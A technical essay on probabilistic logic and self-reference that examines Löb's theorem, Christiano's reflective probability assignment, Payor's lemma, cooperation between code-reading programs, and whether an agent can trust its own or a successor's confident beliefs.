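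The same argument does not work for provability. PA proves ¬F and therefore also proves □¬F, but it cannot prove that F is unprovable, because it cannot rule out that it is inconsistent, in which case both F and ¬F would have proofs. An agent that relies on proofs therefore cannot know that it does not prove a contradiction. By definition, however, a sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 90%, so an agent that knows this about its beliefs knows that it does not confidently believe a contradiction.

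Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) gives an informal reason to expect the difference. For provability, Löb's theorem makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x. But someone can think that their opinion about x is very probably accurate while giving x a low probability. For example, I can be confident in my judgement about whether a lottery ticket will win while thinking that it will lose.

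Some readers of Armstrong's post asked how anyone could know that a system meeting these conditions was consistent. We can show consistency for Christiano's assignment if we assume that the theory T it starts from is consistent. The sentences with probability 1 cannot contradict each other, because P is coherent. Since P(F) = 0, outer reflection gives probability 1 to P('F') < 1−a for every a < 1. The set of sentences with probability 1 therefore contains □_a F → F and ¬F, so it is a counterexample even without the assumption about sums.

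### Exact self-knowledge

Armstrong combined the two arguments to show that no consistent system satisfying D1′ and D2′ can have exact knowledge of its own probabilities and also prove that they sum to 1. Exact knowledge would mean that D3′ holds with no extra error, so Löb's proof would go through. If the system could also prove that probabilities sum to 1, it would prove □_a F → F, and Löb's theorem would then give ⊢ F. The result also holds if the system can prove the sum only up to an arbitrarily small error.

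Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same conflict in KD45, the standard logic of belief, which has no probabilities. An agent in KD45 believes whatever the logic proves, applies modus ponens to its beliefs, knows what it believes, and never believes a contradiction. The first three properties are D1, D2 and D3 with "believes" in place of "proves", and they yield Löb's theorem if the agent can also consider self-referential sentences. By the fourth property, the logic proves that the agent does not believe F, and so it proves "if the agent believes F, then F". The agent therefore believes this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it believes F, which contradicts the fourth property.

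Ahrenbach concludes that we must drop one of the axioms, because a logic without self-referential sentences would be unsuitable for agents that reason as people do. Armstrong's conditions offer a milder remedy by keeping all four properties but allowing a small error in the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs.

The liar sentence justifies this error independently of Löb's theorem, because it makes exact self-knowledge contradict the rules of probability. One commenter had asked whether the error had any justification apart from blocking Löb's theorem, and another replied that he could see none.

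### Which conditions does Christiano's assignment meet?

Readers asked Armstrong about two technical points his post left unclear. One was what "for every b" means in conditions like D3′. A commenter put the quantifiers inside the formulas and got something quite different. Armstrong replied that they belong outside, so that there is a separate condition for each choice of numbers. He said the system proves each of these conditions but does not prove a single statement covering them all.

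This matters because a quantifier inside the system could remove the error. If the system were nearly certain of the sentence "for every b > a, φ has probability at least 1−b", D3′ would become exact, because that sentence is equivalent to "φ has probability at least 1−a". Accepting the case for each b separately does not require accepting the general statement. A coherent assignment that satisfies outer reflection can give every case probability 1 and the general statement probability 0, because, as *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves, it puts all its probability on theories with non-standard numbers.

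The other question was whether Christiano's assignment meets the three conditions. One commenter was sure that it meets D1′ but could not tell whether it meets D2′. We can check each condition with outer reflection, taking ⊢ φ to mean P(φ) = 1. D1′ holds because if P(φ) = 1, then for any number a below 1, the statement P('φ') > a also has probability 1.

For D3′, take a = 0.04 and b = 0.05. If P(φ) is above 0.95, then P is certain of □_0.05 φ. A second use of outer reflection makes P certain that □_0.05 φ has a probability as close to 1 as we like, so the right-hand side of D3′ has probability 1. If P(φ) is below 0.96, P is certain that □_0.04 φ is false, so the left-hand side has probability 0. Every value of P(φ) is above 0.95 or below 0.96, so D3′ holds. With a = b = 0.05, neither case would cover P(φ) = 0.95. A comment on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability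 to its own coherence* uses similar reasoning to derive a principle of self-knowledge with some slack, for each sentence separately.

The same method proves D2′ except when the probabilities of φ → ψ, φ and ψ are exactly 1−a, 1−b and 1−a−b, because outer reflection then does not determine the probability P assigns to statements about these values. Christiano's assignment satisfies D2′ if we allow a further arbitrarily small error in the condition. Löb's proof still reaches line 8, with slightly smaller errors in the steps before it, and stops there for the same reason.

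Alternatively, we can require P to assign probability 1 to its own coherence, meaning that its probabilities obey the ordinary rules. D2′ then holds exactly. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states that some assignment satisfies both this requirement and outer reflection, but gives no proof, and the original paper did not establish it. The counterexample to Löb's theorem does not depend on this claim.

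### When any positive probability would be enough

Armstrong's counterexample covers every a below 1, but it leaves a limiting case:

if ⊢ P('A') > 0 → A, then ⊢ A.

For a contradiction F, the argument above shows that P('F') is below every positive number we can name. To refute P('F') > 0, the system would have to prove that P('F') is exactly 0, and D1′ is too weak for that.

Armstrong thought this remnant of Löb's theorem was harmless. Since P('A') only approximates the actual probability P(A), it can be positive even when P(A) is 0, so P('A') > 0 is "almost always" true. If a system can show that P('A') > 0 implies A, it is hardly surprising that A is true. He added that the remnant would not stop identical probabilistic systems from trusting each other up to an arbitrarily small error.

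In some systems the remnant is false as well. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) is the published version of the paper that ruled out exact introspection as an axiom. Its basic theory has a rule that gives probability exactly 1 to whatever the theory proves, and an axiom that the probability of ¬φ is 1 minus the probability of φ. The theory therefore proves that F has probability exactly 0, so it also proves P('F') > 0 → F. The paper shows that the theory is consistent, so it doesn't prove F. An assignment that gave probability 1 to its own coherence would be a counterexample for the same reason. Armstrong's defence is needed only for systems that determine the probability of a contradiction less precisely.

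### Sentences that say they are probably true

A truth-teller is a sentence that asserts its own truth. The version for provability is Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, and Löb's theorem shows that it is provable. Quinn Maurmann wanted a similar result for the probabilistic version, and *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) describes his attempt to get one by proving a probabilistic Löb's theorem.

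Let H be equivalent to □_0.1 H, so that H means "I have probability at least 90%". As with the earlier sentence about 0.5, the possible values of P(H) are 0, 1 and the threshold, 0.9. If P(H) were anything other than 0.9, P would assign probability 1 either to P('H') being above 0.9 or to its being below 0.9, so P(H) would have to be 1 or 0 respectively. The candidate theorem would have required P(H) to be 1, because half of the equivalence is □_0.1 H → H.

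Maurmann thought it possible that some truth-tellers are true, some false and some in between. The fixed-point argument for Christiano's theorem shows that outer reflection does not settle whether H is true. The argument can be restricted to assignments with P(H) = 0. Any assignment that describes such a P correctly is certain that P('H') is below 0.9, so it also gives H probability 0. The map R therefore stays within this smaller set, which is still convex, compact and non-empty, so R has a fixed point there. The same argument works for P(H) = 1. Outer reflection is therefore satisfied both by an assignment that gives H probability 0 and by one that gives it probability 1.

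Maurmann's attempted proof starts from facts about P, whereas Armstrong's starts from what the system can prove about P. Maurmann noticed that Christiano's logic contains what looks like the opposite of Löb's theorem. If P gives any positive probability to "φ has probability at least 90%", then φ does have probability at least 90%. This resembles □□φ → □φ. A sound system cannot prove that formula for every φ, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove the false claim that every sentence, even a contradiction, is provable. Maurmann had checked the proof of Christiano's theorem, so he concluded that the Löbian argument had to fail somewhere.

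To find where, he took an arbitrary sentence θ, such as "Santa Claus exists", and a sentence L equivalent to "if L has positive probability, then θ has probability 1". Suppose P(L) is positive. By outer reflection, P assigns probability 1 to "L has positive probability". Since P also assigns positive probability to L, it must assign positive probability to "θ has probability 1". By the principle just described, θ then has probability 1. So if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is the conditional that L expresses about P.

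We seem to have proved L, but the proof cannot be carried out within P. L is the claim that either P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1, and both equations put a probability exactly at an endpoint. Outer reflection only guarantees that P assigns probability 1 to strict inequalities. In fact, if P(θ) < 1, then P(L) = 0, even though L is true of P.

Maurmann tried to repair the argument by exchanging strict and non-strict inequalities. For P to assign high probability to the statement that L is probable, that statement must use a strict inequality. But for P to assign high probability to the whole conditional, the "if" part must use a non-strict inequality, because denying a non-strict inequality gives a strict one. No choice meets both requirements. Switching between the two kinds of inequality introduces only an arbitrarily small error, but even that breaks Löb's argument.

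### Trust in one belief and trust in all of them

The failure of Löb's theorem removes a reason for thinking that probabilistic self-trust is impossible. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* makes the stronger claim that there is no Löbian obstacle to it, which the counterexample does not support. In the counterexample, the agent trusts its belief about F only because it knows that it does not hold that belief. A builder would gain nothing from knowing that its successor will be right whenever it confidently believes a contradiction.

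Trust in formal proofs also remains difficult. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their theory proves the general statement "whatever this system proves has probability 1". Their proof uses a diagonal sentence, but F is enough to show this. The system already proves that F has probability 0, so the general statement would let it prove that F is unprovable and hence that the system is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same argument applies to "probability at least 90%", since 0 is also below 90%. A computable system can therefore be right to give its theorems high probability but unable to prove that it always does.

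An agent with Christiano's assignment P does have some trust in its ordinary beliefs. For any particular sentence φ, it can be confident that if it is confident of φ, then φ is true, because P gives the conditional □_0.1 φ → φ a probability of at least 0.9. If P(φ) is below 0.9, P gives □_0.1 φ probability 0, so the conditional has probability 1. Otherwise φ has probability at least 0.9, and so does the conditional, because φ implies it.

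But the builder in the Löbian obstacle did not know which action its successor would choose, so it needed the conditional to hold for all the actions at once. Suppose P assigns probability 0.99 to each of a hundred sentences and probability 1 to exactly one of them being false. P then also assigns probability 1 to each sentence having probability above 0.9, so each of the hundred conditionals has probability 0.99, but the probability that they are all true is 0.

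## Which Löb-style results survive for probabilistic belief?

Löb's theorem obstructs trust in successors, but it also helps programs that read each other's code cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the sentence C, "FairBot cooperates", is equivalent to □C. This makes C a Henkin sentence, so by Löb's theorem C is provable and both copies cooperate. If FairBot required only 90% confidence, C would be equivalent to □_0.1 C. C would then be the truth-teller H, which can have probability 0 under outer reflection, so cooperation is no longer guaranteed when Löb's theorem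 fails for high probability.

### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, recovered cooperation by another route, using a lemma of James Payor:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem has the simpler premise □x → x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Payor's premise is that verifying this trustworthiness is enough to make the group cooperate.

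Abram Demski proved a version for belief in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*. It needs two rules:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ P('φ') = 1.
- If ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ P('φ') ≤ P('ψ').

Fix an error a between 0 and 1. The first rule is that the system believes its theorems: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □_a φ. The second is that belief is monotone: if ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ □_a φ → □_a ψ. Now suppose ⊢ □_a(□_a x → x) → x. Then the system proves each of the following lines.

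| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□_a x → x) | a conditional is true if its "then" part is |
| 2 | □_a x → □_a(□_a x → x) | monotone belief, from line 1 |
| 3 | □_a(□_a x → x) → x | the premise |
| 4 | □_a x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □_a(□_a x → x) | the system believes its theorem in line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

With □ in place of □_a, the same lines prove the original lemma. Line 2 then follows from D1 and D2, and line 5 from D1. The proof needs no diagonal sentence and no D3. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a cooperation proof that first proves Löb's theorem.

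Monotone belief is weaker than ordinary distribution, the rule that □_a(φ → ψ) and □_a φ together give □_a ψ. That rule is false for probabilities because the errors add up, as in D2′, and we can conclude only □_2a ψ. Löb's proof needs the rule because it combines □S → φ with □S, and neither is a theorem. Payor's proof doesn't need it, because the implication in line 1 is a theorem and using it adds no error. Payor's proof also doesn't use D3′, the step at which Löb's proof fails.

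### The two premises compared on a contradiction

In Armstrong's counterexample, the system proves □_a F → F for a contradiction F, which satisfies the premise of Löb's theorem, but it does not prove F.

F satisfies Payor's premise if the system proves □_a(□_a F → F) → F. The system already proves □_a F → F, and therefore □_a(□_a F → F), so it would also prove F and be inconsistent. Any system that obeys Demski's rules satisfies the premise only for its theorems. It does so for all of them, because if x is a theorem, so is every conditional that ends in x.

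The lemma also applies to a sentence that resembles the truth-teller. Let K be equivalent to □_0.1(□_0.1 K → K). The right-to-left direction of this equivalence is the premise of Payor's lemma, so the system proves K.

### Are Demski's rules consistent?

Demski labelled his result "too good to be true?" and asked readers to check it. His two rules are trivially consistent on their own, because we could give every sentence probability 1. To exclude this, he suggested two more rules: a refuted sentence has probability 0, and P('φ') + P('ψ') = P('φ∧ψ') + P('φ∨ψ'). He did not know whether all four were consistent together. They state facts about the probabilities in the same logic whose sentences receive those probabilities, so a liar sentence might produce a contradiction. Christiano's theorem did not settle the question, because outer reflection concerns the probabilities an assignment gives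 to statements about its own values, while the lemma depends on the probabilities it gives to the rules those values obey.

Kumar (2023) argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that Demski's rules for □_a hold in Christiano's logic, which is known to be consistent. The argument assumes that T proves φ exactly when P(φ) = 1. Demski replied that this assumption is false. The sentence A from earlier, equivalent to P('A') < 1, must have probability 1, but it is not true and T does not prove it. Kumar has since added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused, though he stands by some of its core intuitions.

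The argument still fails if ⊢ φ is read as "P(φ) = 1" throughout. Monotone belief then holds except where φ and ψ both have probability exactly 1−a. Kumar treats □_a φ as false whenever P(φ) is at or below the threshold, but outer reflection does not determine whether □_a φ is true at the threshold itself. The sentence K shows that this exception matters. Suppose P(K) = 0.9, P is certain that P('K') ≥ 0.9, and P gives probability 0.1 to P('□_0.1 K → K') being infinitesimally below 0.9. K is then false with probability 0.1, consistent with P(K) = 0.9. The fixed-point argument, restricted to assignments of this kind, shows that one of them satisfies outer reflection. Under that assignment, Payor's premise has probability 1 but K has probability 0.9.

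Demski's rules are nevertheless consistent. The basic theory in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* is consistent and already includes the first rule, and a short argument covers all four. If the symbol P stands for any coherent assignment, every sentence of the language is true or false. A new assignment gives 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones. P then stands for this new assignment, and the process repeats. The theorems of PA and the addition rule are true in every round. If φ is true from some round onwards, P('φ') = 1 is true from the next round onwards, and the other two rules also take effect one round late. A proof uses the rules only finitely often, so every theorem is true from some round onwards, and a contradiction cannot be a theorem. The liar sentence keeps switching between true and false, so the system neither proves nor refutes it.

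The rules are compatible with outer reflection too. The coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of the enlarged system form a convex, compact set, which is nonempty because the system is consistent. All the theorems are true when P is interpreted as any member of this set, so the rest of Christiano's proof works as before. Some assignment therefore satisfies outer reflection and gives probability 1 to K and to everything else that follows from Demski's rules. Here ⊢ has to mean provability in the enlarged system, whereas Kumar's argument in effect required it to mean probability 1.

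### Cooperation at a threshold

Kumar applied the lemma to groups whose members have different confidence thresholds for cooperating. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, and let E be "all three cooperate". Let □_0.05 φ mean that every agent gives φ a probability of at least 95%. Each agent cooperates if its confidence in □_0.05 E → E reaches its threshold. If all three are at least 95% confident of this conditional, they all meet their thresholds and cooperate. So □_0.05(□_0.05 E → E) → E is provable, and by the lemma so is E. The same proof works for any number of agents, though Kumar concedes that their probability assignments would be uncomputable.

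A commenter, dranorter, extended this to unreliable agents. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability only 90% when its requirement is met. All three then cooperate with probability at least 70%, and we can apply the lemma to the sentence "E has probability at least 70%" instead of E. Demski pointed out that the conclusion is much weaker than before, because it concerns how probable the agents think cooperation is. We can infer from it what they will do only if their probabilities are accurate.

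A more serious concern is that an agent might cooperate with a defector. Readers of Critch's post noticed that if an agent could prove that E has no proof, □E → E would be trivially true and the agent would cooperate. With provability this cannot happen, because a consistent system of this strength can never prove that a sentence has no proof. One commenter used D3 to show that a program A that cooperates exactly when □(□A → B) holds, where B is "the opponent cooperates", does so only if B is provable. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) observes that this condition is equivalent to the original FairBot's, so under provability Payor's approach gives a shorter proof about the same program.

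High probability removes this protection. Suppose the third agent in Kumar's group is known to defect whatever happens. The system then refutes E, so □_0.05 E → E is a theorem, as it was for the contradiction F. The first two agents believe this implication with probability 1, so they cooperate and the third takes advantage of them. They cooperate because they are sure the third will defect, although Kumar described the rule as a formal version of cooperating only if there are no defectors.

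They could instead cooperate only when they are 95% sure that the others will. Unlike the rule that guarantees cooperation, this one protects them from a known defector. But when such agents meet one another, the statement that they cooperate is again a truth-teller, and outer reflection does not rule out that they all defect.

### Trust, belief and choosing an action

Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls □x → x the reliability of a belief and □(□x → x) trust in it. For provability, trust and belief are equivalent. Belief implies trust by line 2 of Payor's proof, and trust implies belief by Löb's theorem carried out inside the system. Only the first implication holds for probabilistic belief, as the lottery ticket example showed.

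Demski wanted to use these results for decisions in general. The procedure based on Löb's theorem searches for consequences of each action and takes the action with the best consequence it can find. If the agent arranges for its belief in some good x to make x true, x follows by Löb's theorem. But the method is fragile, because whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether one reasons in PA and the other in a slightly stronger system, even if both are highly confident that both systems are sound.

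A procedure based on Payor's lemma would make x follow from trust in x. Critch's strategy does this for a single game where cooperation is already defined, and Demski tried to generalise it. For provability the two procedures seem closely related, because □x → x is provable exactly when x is, but this equivalence is Löb's theorem and fails for probability. Demski had not found a way to derive a procedure for the probabilistic case, and he doubted that his analogy was the right one. A general version of Critch's strategy also seemed to need data about the other agents to be supplied to it, which he thought unnatural. The case of the known defector shows that the procedure must also not act on trust that comes only from certainty that x is false.

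### Does the lemma bring the obstacle back?

If a form of Löb's theorem survives for belief, the Löbian obstacle might survive with it. We can test this on an example from *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025). Someone offers a program chocolate, or shows it another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors starting from it. Our program takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if it can prove that Y is good.

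To accept a copy of itself, a program X must prove "if Y is provably good, then Y is good" for every Y. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, then "Y is good" is a contradiction F. X must therefore prove □F → F, so by Löb's theorem its system is inconsistent.

If 90% confidence is enough for acceptance, this case requires only □_0.1 F → F, which is a harmless theorem. Payor's lemma would bring the obstacle back only if the program also had to prove □_0.1(□_0.1 F → F) → F, which self-acceptance does not require. A builder needs its confident beliefs about a successor to be true, but it has no reason to claim that trusting those beliefs would make the successor good. The program still needs the conditional for every Y, including those whose goodness it can neither prove nor refute, and the lemma does not help with those.

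Payor avoided the original difficulty by changing the definition. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. Our program accepts only such successors, so it can immediately prove itself good. The definition also works with "believed with 90% confidence" in place of "provably", but it only postpones the need for trust. Concluding that a later successor takes the chocolate still requires inferring that the successor is good from the belief that it is.

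The new definition refers to itself, and a commenter worried that it might have many solutions, so that a program would trust exact copies of itself but not successors built around a different solution. He withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. That proof is not available for the probabilistic version, which uses 90% confidence, so the objection still applies there.

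## Can an agent believe that its confident beliefs are true?

Payor's program could approve itself, but it could not infer "my successor is good" from "I believe that my successor is good". An agent that acts on probabilities needs the same inference, but can have only weak forms of it. For any one sentence φ, it can give a high probability to "if I am confident of φ, then φ". It cannot be certain of this for every φ, and when it learns what probability it assigns to φ, it cannot always give φ that probability. It must also give probability 0 to the general claim that it knows its own probabilities.

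These results apply to any coherent assignment P that obeys outer reflection, which means that whenever the probability P assigns to a sentence lies strictly between a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

### One belief at a time

For every sentence φ and every error a,

P(□_a φ → φ) ≥ 1−a.

The proof for the earlier case, a = 0.1, works for every a. If P(φ) is below 1−a, P assigns probability 0 to the "if" part of the conditional. Otherwise, the conditional is at least as probable as φ.

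When P(φ) is strictly above the threshold, the conditional has the same probability as φ. For example, if P(φ) = 0.97 and a = 0.1, then P assigns probability 1 to □_0.1 φ, so the conditional has probability 0.97. This kind of trust only restates the probability that P already assigns to φ.

The proof works because P is approximately right about the probability it gives φ. A builder usually doesn't know what probability its successor will give φ. Let Q stand for the successor's assignment, and consider the sentence "if Q('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ". Outer reflection places no condition on Q, so neither half of the proof applies. The builder might give probability 0.5 to the successor becoming confident of φ, and expect φ to be false whenever that happens. The conditional then has probability 0.5. The guarantee carries over if the builder can prove that Q and P give φ the same probability. But a builder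 wants a successor that has seen more evidence or computed for longer, and it has no such proof for that successor.

The builder also needs the conditional for every action the successor might choose. If there are n actions, and the conditional for each has probability at least 1−a, then all n hold with probability at least 1−na. With a = 0.01, this lower bound is 0 at a hundred actions, and the earlier example of a hundred sentences shows that the true probability can be that low.

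Replacing the many conditionals with a single one, about the sentence "the action that the successor takes will achieve the goal", does not solve the problem. This conditional has probability at least 1−a, but its "if" part means that the builder is confident that the successor will act well, which is what the builder was trying to establish. The successor is confident in a different sentence, "b achieves the goal", where b is the particular action it has chosen.

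One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post thought the problem of trusting future copies was largely solved, apart from finding a P that is both defined and computable. This seems right for exact copies and one named sentence at a time, but it does not cover the builder's usual situation.

### Certainty about every belief

Could P be certain of □_a φ → φ for every φ, instead of merely giving it probability 1−a? For any a strictly between 0 and 1, it could not. Let λ be a sentence with

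λ ↔ ¬□_a λ,

so that λ is a liar sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1−a". Since □_a λ is equivalent to ¬λ, the conditional □_a λ → λ is equivalent to ¬λ → λ, and therefore to λ. Suppose P is certain of the conditional. Then P(λ) = 1, which is above 1−a, so outer reflection makes P certain of □_a λ. But that sentence is equivalent to ¬λ, so P(λ) = 0, which is a contradiction.

Outer reflection implies that P(λ) = 1−a. The conditional therefore also has probability 1−a, so no better bound can hold for all sentences.

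The bound still improves on provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when φ is a theorem of PA. With a = 0.001, P assigns the corresponding conditional a probability of at least 99.9% for every sentence φ.

When a = 0, however, the bound 1−a is 1, so for each φ, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that if φ has probability 1, then φ is true. Philosophers call this principle Factivity. It conflicts with Necessitation, the rule that if a theory proves φ, it also proves that φ has probability 1. Take the earlier sentence A, which is equivalent to P('A') < 1. If P('A') were 1, A would be true by Factivity, and so P('A') would be below 1. A theory with Factivity therefore proves P('A') < 1, and hence A. By Necessitation it also proves P('A') = 1, so it is inconsistent.

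*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* points out that the same choice arises for theories of truth. The Friedman–Sheard theory excludes Factivity, and the Kripke–Feferman theory excludes Necessitation. The paper's own basic theory includes Necessitation, so it cannot include Factivity. Christiano's assignment instead gives probability 1 to every instance of Factivity but satisfies Necessitation only up to an arbitrarily small error. For example, A has probability 1, but the sentence "A has probability 1" has probability 0.

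This certainty is less useful than it looks. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Demski and Christiano worked out that P assigns probability 1 to slightly too many strict inequalities about itself and to slightly too few non-strict ones. "φ has probability at least 1" is a non-strict inequality, and P can assign it probability 0 even when P(φ) = 1. For A, the conditional has probability 1 only because its "if" part has probability 0. A belief that a successor is safe will also rarely have probability 1.

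### Learning one's own probability

A conditional such as □_a φ → φ can be probable merely because its "if" part is improbable, as in Armstrong's counterexample to Löb's theorem. Conditional probability avoids this, because it considers only the cases where the condition holds. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use it to express trust in equation 7.22 of their paper on tiling agents. With P₁ for the builder's assignment and P₀ for the successor's, the equation is

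P₁(φ | P₀('φ') = p) = p.

The bar means "given that". If the builder learned that its successor gives φ a probability of 80%, it would give φ 80% too. This equation is closer to what a builder needs, because the builder can apply it before knowing what probability the successor gives φ.

An agent that plans to keep its present beliefs should be able to put its own assignment in both places:

P(φ | P('φ') = p) = p.

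P may give probability 0 to every exact value of P('φ'), so it's safer to condition on a range. If the equation held for every p ≥ 0.9, then φ would have probability at least 0.9 given that P('φ') ≥ 0.9.

Now take λ with a = 0.1, so that λ ↔ P('λ') < 0.9. P(λ) is 0.9, and the condition P('λ') ≥ 0.9 has probability 0.1, since it is equivalent to ¬λ. Given this condition, λ is false:

P(λ | P('λ') ≥ 0.9) = 0.

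λ has probability 1 given the opposite condition, P('λ') < 0.9. So an agent that learned that its confidence in λ had reached 90% would have to assign λ probability 0, but if it learned that its confidence was slightly below 90%, it would have to become certain of λ.

For most ranges, nothing this extreme can happen. If P(φ) lies strictly inside a range, P already assigns probability 1 to P('φ') lying there, so conditioning on this changes nothing. If P(φ) is a positive distance outside the range, the condition has probability 0 and the conditional probability is undefined. Conditioning can be informative only when P(φ) is exactly at an endpoint of the range. Outer reflection does not determine what happens in that case, and λ is an example where the result is as bad as possible. So an agent that applies the equation to itself can learn something from it only at an endpoint, where the equation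 can fail.

With a separate successor, the builder can be uncertain about P₀('φ'), so the equation is nontrivial. But it still cannot hold for every sentence. Let μ be equivalent to P₀('μ') < 0.9. A successor that obeys outer reflection gives μ probability 0.9. A builder that learns this can deduce that μ is false, so it should give μ probability 0, not the 0.9 that the equation requires. Whatever value of P₀('μ') the builder learns, it should give μ probability 0 or 1, and this never equals the value it learned.

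The builder is being reasonable here, because it can use the successor's exact probability, which the successor knows only approximately. One could limit the equation to sentences that do not mention P₀, but then the builder would have no trust in the successor's beliefs about itself. Logical inductors keep a softened form of self-trust that replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual condition.

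### The inner reflection principle

So far P has reasoned about its probabilities for particular sentences. The inner reflection principle is the corresponding general statement, written entirely inside the language:

for all φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

This is a single sentence of L', so P assigns it a probability. An agent that believed this sentence could reason about its own self-knowledge in general, without checking each value separately. MIRI announced Christiano's framework in 2013 as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning, so it is natural to ask how much of this principle an agent using P can believe.

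One case of the principle is already improbable. With λ ↔ P('λ') < 0.9 as before, take the case

if P('λ') < 0.9, then P('P('λ') < 0.9') = 1.

The "if" part is equivalent to λ and has probability 0.9. The "then" part is the statement that P is certain of the "if" part. By outer reflection, P is certain that the probability of the "if" part is below, say, 0.95. The "then" part therefore has probability 0, and the whole case has probability 0.1.

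The general principle implies this case, so the principle can have probability at most 0.1. A liar sentence with threshold 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.01, and we can choose a threshold as close to 1 as we like. The inner reflection principle therefore has probability 0.

Yet the principle is true if the symbol P stands for the actual values of P, as Christiano noted in 2013. The case above is then trivially true, since P(λ) is exactly 0.9 and not below it. But P gives probability 0.9 to the symbol's value being infinitesimally below 0.9, which would make the "if" part true and the "then" part false. Fallenstein drew the general lesson in the 2013 discussion that P gives probability 0 to the counterparts, inside the language, of some true statements about P.

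Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and the inner reflection principle holds", where coherence includes giving probability 1 to the theorems of T. A later forum post stated that no coherent P that obeys outer reflection gives R positive probability. A single diagonal sentence is enough to prove this.

Suppose P(R) = e, with e > 0. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G with

G ↔ P('G∧R') < ½P('R').

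In effect, G is a liar sentence that says "given R, my probability is below one half". The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Suppose that R and G are both true. Some rational number c lies strictly between P('G∧R') and ½P('R'). By inner reflection, P gives probability 1 to P('G∧R') < c and to P('R') > 2c. Together these imply G, so by coherence P('G') = 1, and therefore P('G∧R') = P('R'). But according to G, P('G∧R') is less than half of P('R'), which is impossible because probabilities are not negative.
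2. We can carry out step 1 in T, so P is certain that R and G are not both true. Hence P(G∧R) = 0.
3. Now choose a rational number c between 0 and e/2. Since P(G∧R) is below c and P(R) is above 2c, outer reflection makes P certain that P('G∧R') < c and that P('R') > 2c. So P is certain of G.
4. If P(G) = 1, then P(G∧R) = P(R) = e. This contradicts step 2, because e is positive.

Steps 1 and 3 use almost the same reasoning. In step 1 we apply it to the symbol P under the assumption R, and in step 3 to the actual assignment.

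The coherence half of R is not to blame. The λ argument shows that the inner reflection principle has probability 0 by itself.

### Conditioning on one's own reliability

The forum post came from a plan its author had worked on with Christiano and Fallenstein for a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and through them about itself. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle.

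They hoped that P would give R some positive probability, however small. An agent could then condition on R, replacing P(φ) with

P(φ | R) = P(φ∧R) / P(R).

The new assignment would give R probability 1. If it also gave positive probability to the corresponding claim about itself, the agent could condition again, and so on, gaining more power to reason about itself each time. The theories T0, T1, T2, … gained strength in a similar way, but someone had to add each new soundness principle as an axiom. Here the agent would build on its own initial confidence in its reliability, and a probability of one in a billion would have been enough for the first step.

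Since P(R) = 0, the formula divides 0 by 0 and the plan cannot start. Later evidence does not help, because conditioning on anything with positive probability leaves the probability of R at 0.

One possible way around this is for the symbol's value P('R') to be a positive infinitesimal, even though P(R) is 0. The ratio of P('φ∧R') to P('R') would then be defined inside the language, although the ratio of the actual probabilities is not.

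A decision problem from the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why such ratios are unreliable. Let M be equivalent to P('M') < 0.1, so that P(M) = 0.1. An agent can take a gamble that pays 10 if M is false and 0 if M is true, or a safe payment of 5. The gamble seems worth 9. But suppose the agent evaluates each option conditional on choosing it, and P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing the safe payment. The probability that the agent gambles is then 0, or infinitesimal inside the language. Outer reflection allows the ratio of P('M and the agent gambles') to P('the agent gambles') to exceed one half. If it does, the gamble looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes the safe payment, as predicted.

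Another participant who had run into similar problems tentatively concluded that outer reflection is too weak for this kind of agent. Outer reflection need not hold conditional on an action the agent does not take. The same weakness would affect conditioning on R, so an infinitesimal P('R') does not make the plan work without some further principle.

One could also give up outer reflection and keep certainty about R. The forum post says that a coherent assignment of this kind exists but leaves out the proof. When T is PA, a construction from the fixed-point proof provides one. It interprets the symbol P as an assignment P₀ that obeys outer reflection, then gives probability 1 to the sentences that are true under this interpretation and 0 to the rest. R is one of these true sentences, so the new assignment gives it probability 1.

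However, the new assignment expresses trust in P₀, not in itself. The sentence A, which is equivalent to P('A') < 1, shows the difference. P₀ gives A probability 1, so A is false when P stands for P₀. The new assignment therefore gives A probability 0, but gives probability 1 to the statement that P('A') = 1. An agent that took P to describe its own beliefs would be certain that it gives A probability 1, when it actually gives A probability 0.

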